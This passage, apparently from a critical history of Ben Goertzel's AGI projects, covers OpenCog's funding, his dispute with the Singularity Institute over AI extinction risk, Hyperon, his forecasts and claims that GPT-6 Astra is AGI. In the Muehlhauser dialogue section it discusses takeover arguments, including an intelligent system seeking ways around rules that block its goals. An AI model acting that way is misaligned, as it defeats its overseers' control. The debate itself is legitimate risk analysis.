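The Singularity Institute nevertheless became a sponsor of Goertzel's work. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the Institute funded a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time developer, Joel Pitt, in January 2008. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research. *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, describes him as being in charge of the Institute's whole research division. But in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel wrote that he had directed no research at the Singularity Institute apart from OpenCog.

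Tyler Emerson, who then led the Institute, seems to have had the idea for the funding. It may also have helped the Institute's image. According to one account from inside the organisation, OpenCog was an answer to people who would not support an institute that wrote no code, and Goertzel's appointment was an answer to those who wanted academic credentials, but neither changed much. After Michael Vassar succeeded Emerson, the Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel eventually gave up his title and stayed on as an adviser.

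The arrangement puzzled some readers of LessWrong, the forum associated with Yudkowsky's writing. One asked how the Institute could persuade anyone to give up building an AGI while its own research director was helping a colleague build one with a Chinese government grant. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each "convinced the other is mostly harmless". When somebody asked whether he meant that Goertzel thought sanely about the risks or that Goertzel was unlikely to succeed, he answered, "Wholly perceived impotence." This fits his 2005 warning, but it meant he was comfortable with Goertzel's project only because he expected it to fail.

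### The "Scary Idea"

By October 2010, commenters on Goertzel's blog were telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. He responded with an essay on the IEET site attacking what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could not find a clear written argument for this idea, so he assembled one from four premises.

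One premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, although he thought that great intelligence might bring empathy with it. He gave a better reply in 2012, pointing out that nobody proposes to build a random mind. Developers would give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, and raise it among people. That makes the odds for random minds much less relevant, but developers who try to give an AGI friendly goals can still fail.

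If human values are fragile, an AGI with roughly human values might not be good enough, because it might soon lose all respect for the real ones. Goertzel thought human values "fairly robust", since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But all those forms arose among creatures with the same basic biology, a point he had made himself in 2002 when he called it foolish to expect an AGI to arrive at human morals on its own.

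Another premise was that a hard takeoff was fairly likely once AGI reached a certain level. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. The remaining premise was that a takeoff without a provably friendly design would almost certainly go badly. Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely that was and thought researchers would have to experiment with early AGIs to learn what affected the odds.

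If a reader gives even odds to a hard takeoff and even odds to its ending in extinction, the chance of extinction is one in four. This is well short of "highly likely", so doubts like Goertzel's undermine the Scary Idea as he defined it, but few people would call a project with that risk safe. He therefore needed other reasons for going ahead. He argued that a practical AGI could probably never be proved safe, that AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies, and that humanity would not stop developing it. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs as weapons.

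Goertzel's alternative was to improve the odds without a guarantee. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, recommended teaching an AGI ethics in stages, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. The Institute had paid his co-author, Joel Pitt, to work on OpenCog. Their advice on self-improvement partly answers Yudkowsky's request of 2000, though they hoped to prevent a fast rise at the start instead of designing an AI that could survive one. They also advised developing AGI "sooner not later", before better infrastructure let careless developers rush ahead by brute force. This advice is in tension with keeping self-improvement slow, because a team trying to finish first has less time.

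### The Muehlhauser dialogue

In a 2012 debate with Goertzel, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view there but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a book-length case in *Superintelligence*. In an essay named after the book, Goertzel (2015) summarised the book's claim as "a potentially major existential risk", which is again weaker than near-certain extinction.

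Much of the debate concerned whether a superintelligence could have a ridiculous goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it could, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not determine what they are. Such a machine would also have a reason to keep its goal, since giving it up would mean fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel answered that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds must also rely on unconscious processes. He expected these processes to lead a mind away from stupid goals as it developed in contact with the world.

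Goertzel's argument relied on much the same drift that had worried him in 2002, when he feared it would erode an AI's friendliness. He was now counting on it to remove bad goals. Both effects are possible, but the drift is reassuring only if it tends towards goals that humans can live with. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument even that it would lead minds away from stupid goals.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses Bostrom's claim that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Goertzel objected that "a wide range" need not include the AIs people build, especially if people engineer those AIs carefully. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system makes plans and would look for ways around any rule that kept it from a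 useful step. Goertzel doubted that anyone could usefully describe a superhuman mind as optimising anything, and compared the attempt to a dog viewing a human as an "eating and mating power".

At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said that both sides' intuitions were much stronger than their arguments. He felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would be benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could rationally defend only the claim that this seemed plausible. Earlier in the dialogue he had described the OpenCog design as "maybe 50% implemented", not much more than he had estimated for Novamente five years before.

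## Hyperon, newer forecasts and explanations for the missed ones, 2017–2026

According to OpenCog's roadmap, an AGI would be making larger improvements to its own code by 2023. In October 2023, Goertzel and his colleagues introduced Hyperon, an unfinished and mostly new system meant to replace OpenCog. By then, he had also found a new way to fund his research.

### SingularityNET and Sophia

In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers offer AI programs as services. Customers, which can include other AI programs, pay in the marketplace's own cryptocurrency. The payments run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so no single company controls it. SingularityNET first sold this currency in December 2017 and raised about $36 million in roughly a minute.

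Much of the publicity came from Sophia, a talking humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Goertzel was the company's chief scientist (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*, 2020). OpenCog controlled some of Sophia's conversations, but the robot also recited scripts and gave chatbot-style replies. Saudi Arabia nevertheless declared it a citizen, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared the performance to a conjuring trick. Goertzel acknowledged that Sophia was not an AGI. Sophia's fame is poor evidence of what OpenCog could do, because audiences could rarely tell which software was producing its replies.

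### What Hyperon changed

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to the older system, now called OpenCog Classic. The developers kept its underlying theory of how minds work but redesigned the software to make it more scalable, easier to use and mathematically more elegant.

OpenCog Classic normally kept its knowledge in one machine's memory. Hyperon's AtomSpace can span many machines, which matters if a mind needs billions of atoms, as Goertzel has believed since Webmind.

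Classic was also awkward to program. Developers mostly used general-purpose languages such as Python and Scheme to create and connect atoms. Hyperon has its own language, MeTTa, in which programs work by matching patterns. If the AtomSpace contains (parent Anna Bob), the pattern (parent Anna $x) finds Bob. MeTTa programs are made of atoms, so a program can find and rewrite other programs or itself. A seed AI would need an ability like this to improve its own design.

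The third change lets Hyperon include neural networks, which had no natural place in Classic. Hyperon can have several specialised stores that respond to the same kind of query, and one of them can be a neural network. For example, a language model might generate possible names for Anna's children, and PLN could compare them with other evidence.

These changes make the old theory easier to test at a larger scale, but no more likely to be true. If PLN and MOSES cannot help each other when one gets stuck on a single machine, there is no obvious reason they would do so on a thousand machines.

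The ASI Alliance, a Goertzel-led partnership of SingularityNET and two other blockchain projects, released Hyperon Alpha 1 in Lisbon in 2025. Goertzel said the AtomSpace and MeTTa were now "extremely fast and scalable", though work remained. The announcement gives no measurements, and the alliance said the speed applied to sparse, pattern-heavy tasks and that modules for denser ones were still to come. It has also put the code of an agent called OmegaClaw on GitHub. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published Hyperon score on a standard test of general ability.

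### The forecasts of 2024 to 2026

Goertzel's recent forecasts are mostly about the whole field and no longer carry the condition that people really try. At a 2024 summit in Panama, he said people would most likely build human-level AI in 2029 or 2030, and possibly in 2027 (Al-Sibai, *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*). In *Is the AI Singularity Coming?*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2024) gave Goertzel's range as three to eight years, or 2027 to 2032. Goertzel admitted that he might be wrong and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something".

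After GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Goertzel told the research firm Info-Tech that progress looked exactly as one would expect in the last few years before AGI.

In January 2026, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel called a breakthrough to human-level AGI that year "possible, not probable". His best guess was 2027–28. Later in 2026, in the debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira asked him about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Goertzel agreed that it was still a good estimate, and said the date might be as early as 2027 or slip to 2032. Because he was responding to Kurzweil's forecast, the later date may not mean that he had changed his mind. He expected the first human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within another six to twelve months. He thought this could happen faster, but that a sensible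 AGI would be careful about altering itself.

Goertzel (2026) made his latest statement on the subject on 14 September 2026, writing in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that the technology had come close enough to human-level generality for existential risk to become a mass concern.

None of these dates for AGI has passed, but another of his January predictions has come true. He expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems in 2026, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

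### Money

Shapira also brought up the old ten-year forecast. Goertzel recalled the talk's title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested that people hadn't tried hard enough, Goertzel replied, "The species certainly didn't." In his view, the people with the money took AGI seriously only when ChatGPT could write a college admissions essay.

Goertzel is right that the effort was small until then, and that AI advanced very quickly once huge companies joined in. But those companies spent their money on language models, so their success suggests that a large effort could have brought AGI closer, but not that it would have done so through OpenCog.

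His own projects are a better test of whether OpenCog lacked only money. In 2002 he thought a team of up to 18 people could finish Novamente in one or two years. Even at $150,000 per person, a team of 18 would have cost $2.7 million a year, so the $36 million from the token sale would have paid such a team for 13 years.

This isn't quite fair to Goertzel, since SingularityNET also had a marketplace and a blockchain business to build, and salaries had risen since 2002. He had probably also learned since then how large the job was, but in that case the 2002 estimate was wrong for a reason unrelated to funding. He still considers Hyperon underfunded. In the 2023 paper he joked that if he had thought of starting a digital currency in the 1990s, he would have been Satoshi, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, and Hyperon would be far better funded.

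If a forecast's condition is not met, the forecast is not refuted, but it earns no credit either. It also remains unclear what the forecaster expected overall. Suppose that in 2006 Goertzel gave AGI by 2016 a 50% chance with a huge effort and almost none without it, and gave such an effort a 10% chance of happening. His overall probability would then have been only about 5%, and the title of the talk would have badly misled listeners about it.

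Something like this may have been his real position. He told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2029. If he remembers correctly, he expected it by 2029 but thought a worldwide effort could achieve it by 2016. This cannot excuse the 2002 estimate for the existing team or the OpenCog roadmap, since neither depended on such an effort.

Shapira then asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already included people's habits, since investors invest heavily in a technology only after it has been shown to work in practice. This is a good explanation, but it weakens the funding excuse. If investors reliably behave this way, a forecaster can expect them to ignore an unproven AGI project and should allow for that when choosing a date.

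### A neglected field and slow computers

Goertzel's second explanation is that researchers abandoned the original goal of AI. According to the Hyperon paper, they turned to "narrow AI", meaning systems for particular tasks, when general intelligence proved harder than expected. Goertzel told Shapira that the field he encountered as a student was "locked up in rule-based expert systems" and other dead ends.

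The neglect did make money and colleagues harder to find, but work on narrow problems contributed more to general AI than his account suggests. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, largely to improve machine translation. Few people in 2006 could have foreseen that research on translation would lead to a more general system than one designed to be general from the start.

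The third explanation is inadequate hardware and software. When his self-organising programs of the early 1990s led to nothing practical, Goertzel wondered whether they were too small or the approach was fundamentally flawed. In the 2023 paper he blamed the technology of the time for Webmind's failure as a decentralised system. He and his co-authors added that computers and data had been too scarce for rapid experiments, so researchers had to rely largely on theory.

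The history of neural networks supports him, since they became far more capable when researchers had enough computing power and data to train large ones. Webmind was also too slow for anyone to teach. But with 100 usable premises at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can extend an exhaustive PLN search by only a step and a half. The design therefore still depends on ECAN to guide PLN's searches, which it has done well only in a toy problem.

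Goertzel rejects the idea that scale is enough. "You can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems," he told Shapira. So he still has to show that his own design is smart enough, and the question he asked himself in the 1990s remains open.

### The critics' explanations

Novella, who described himself as a non-expert who follows the field closely, found Goertzel's 2024 forecast far too optimistic. He was unimpressed by the argument from exponential progress because technologies often stall. Airliners, for instance, have not become faster in 50 years. He took the argument from Hyperon more seriously. He thought that connecting perhaps 20 narrow systems was a viable approach and roughly how the brain works, but that nobody knew whether general intelligence would emerge from the connections or the result would be "a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel".

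Hyperon's processes are supposed to do more than pass their output to one another, which is all Novella imagined, but his objection still applies because Goertzel's teams have barely tested cognitive synergy. His guess that AGI was 20 to 30 years away now looks much too cautious.

The shortage of benchmark results makes the objection harder to answer. Goertzel told Info-Tech that he doesn't much trust benchmarks. As a teenager he was impressed that a simple program could beat him at checkers, and he learned that a machine can do well on a task without the general intelligence a person would use for it. That is a good reason to treat a high score on one test as weak evidence of generality, but without any scores, outsiders have only the developers' opinion.

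Frequent rewrites are part of the problem. Each new system, from Webmind to Hyperon, needed years of engineering before anyone could test the theory on it, and the team could readily blame the old system's failure on its faults. Goertzel and his colleagues argue that "branded software systems" matter less than the ideas in them, which survive from one system to the next. PLN, for example, did carry over. But if the ideas are what matter, the team has had more than two decades to get results from them and cannot treat each new system as a fresh start.

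Optimism about AI is also common. In a 2012 study of 95 published predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the prediction was made. Goertzel's forecasts were shorter still, at three to ten years. General optimism doesn't explain everything, though, because many forecasters have recently erred in the other direction. Shapira recalled that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI around 2050 until GPT-3 appeared, then made their forecast about a decade earlier, and another decade earlier after GPT-4. Shapira had also expected it around 2050. Goertzel was too early in 2006, but he was right to think that AGI deserved attention long before most people gave it any.

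A more specific cause is that Goertzel estimated how long the remaining work would take by looking at his design, when he could have looked at how long his previous estimates had lasted. At the pace of 2002 to 2007, for example, Novamente would not have been complete until 2022, even with no setbacks or rewrites.

### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model qualified as AGI. He was more cautious at the press briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".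 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then said that "AGI has arrived".

A week later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, and noted that none is generally accepted. These include Turing's imitation game and Goertzel's Robot Student Test, which requires a robot to earn a university degree. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

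Goertzel leads the AGI Society, and his project competes with OpenAI's, so the society is not a neutral judge. But the evidence it collected included strong results for Astra, which solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The benchmark's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed, and suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

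Goertzel has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI by themselves. In January 2023 he judged ChatGPT's contribution to be "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit". In the title of a 2024 essay, he called OpenAI's o1 a big step, "But Not Exactly Towards AGI". By 2026 he thought a language model could be a valuable part of an AGI, as a "knowledge oracle" for a system built around another design. He told Shapira that language models reason without enough contact with reality, remember poorly and are not very creative. He also objected that developers freeze a model's weights after training, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works.

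Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores give some support to the complaint about memory. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. But the adapter was a simple addition and did not require a new cognitive architecture. Marcus saw support for another of Goertzel's beliefs, that an AGI needs symbols, in the compact symbolic descriptions Astra wrote of the environments it explored. However, Astra is not known to contain anything like PLN.

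Of Goertzel's criticisms of language models, the one about creativity has held up worst. He said that they recombine what they have learned "in a shallow way", which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results they helped produce in 2026. His best reply is that such results come from a language model working with other software, such as a program that checks proofs. VentureBeat also noted that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

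This reply makes the claim about language models *alone* easier to defend but less important. If a model with a memory and a proof checker no longer counts as a language model alone, hardly any leading AI product does, and Goertzel could be right even if OpenAI reaches AGI first. Such a system's success would support his general view that AGI needs several methods working together, but would not show that the AtomSpace, MeTTa or cognitive synergy was necessary.

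If one of the big companies builds an undisputed AGI in 2029, Goertzel will therefore have forecast the year correctly, even though his design proved unnecessary and the progress owed little to his own systems. But when Shapira asked whether he would speed up all AI research if he could, Goertzel said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway."
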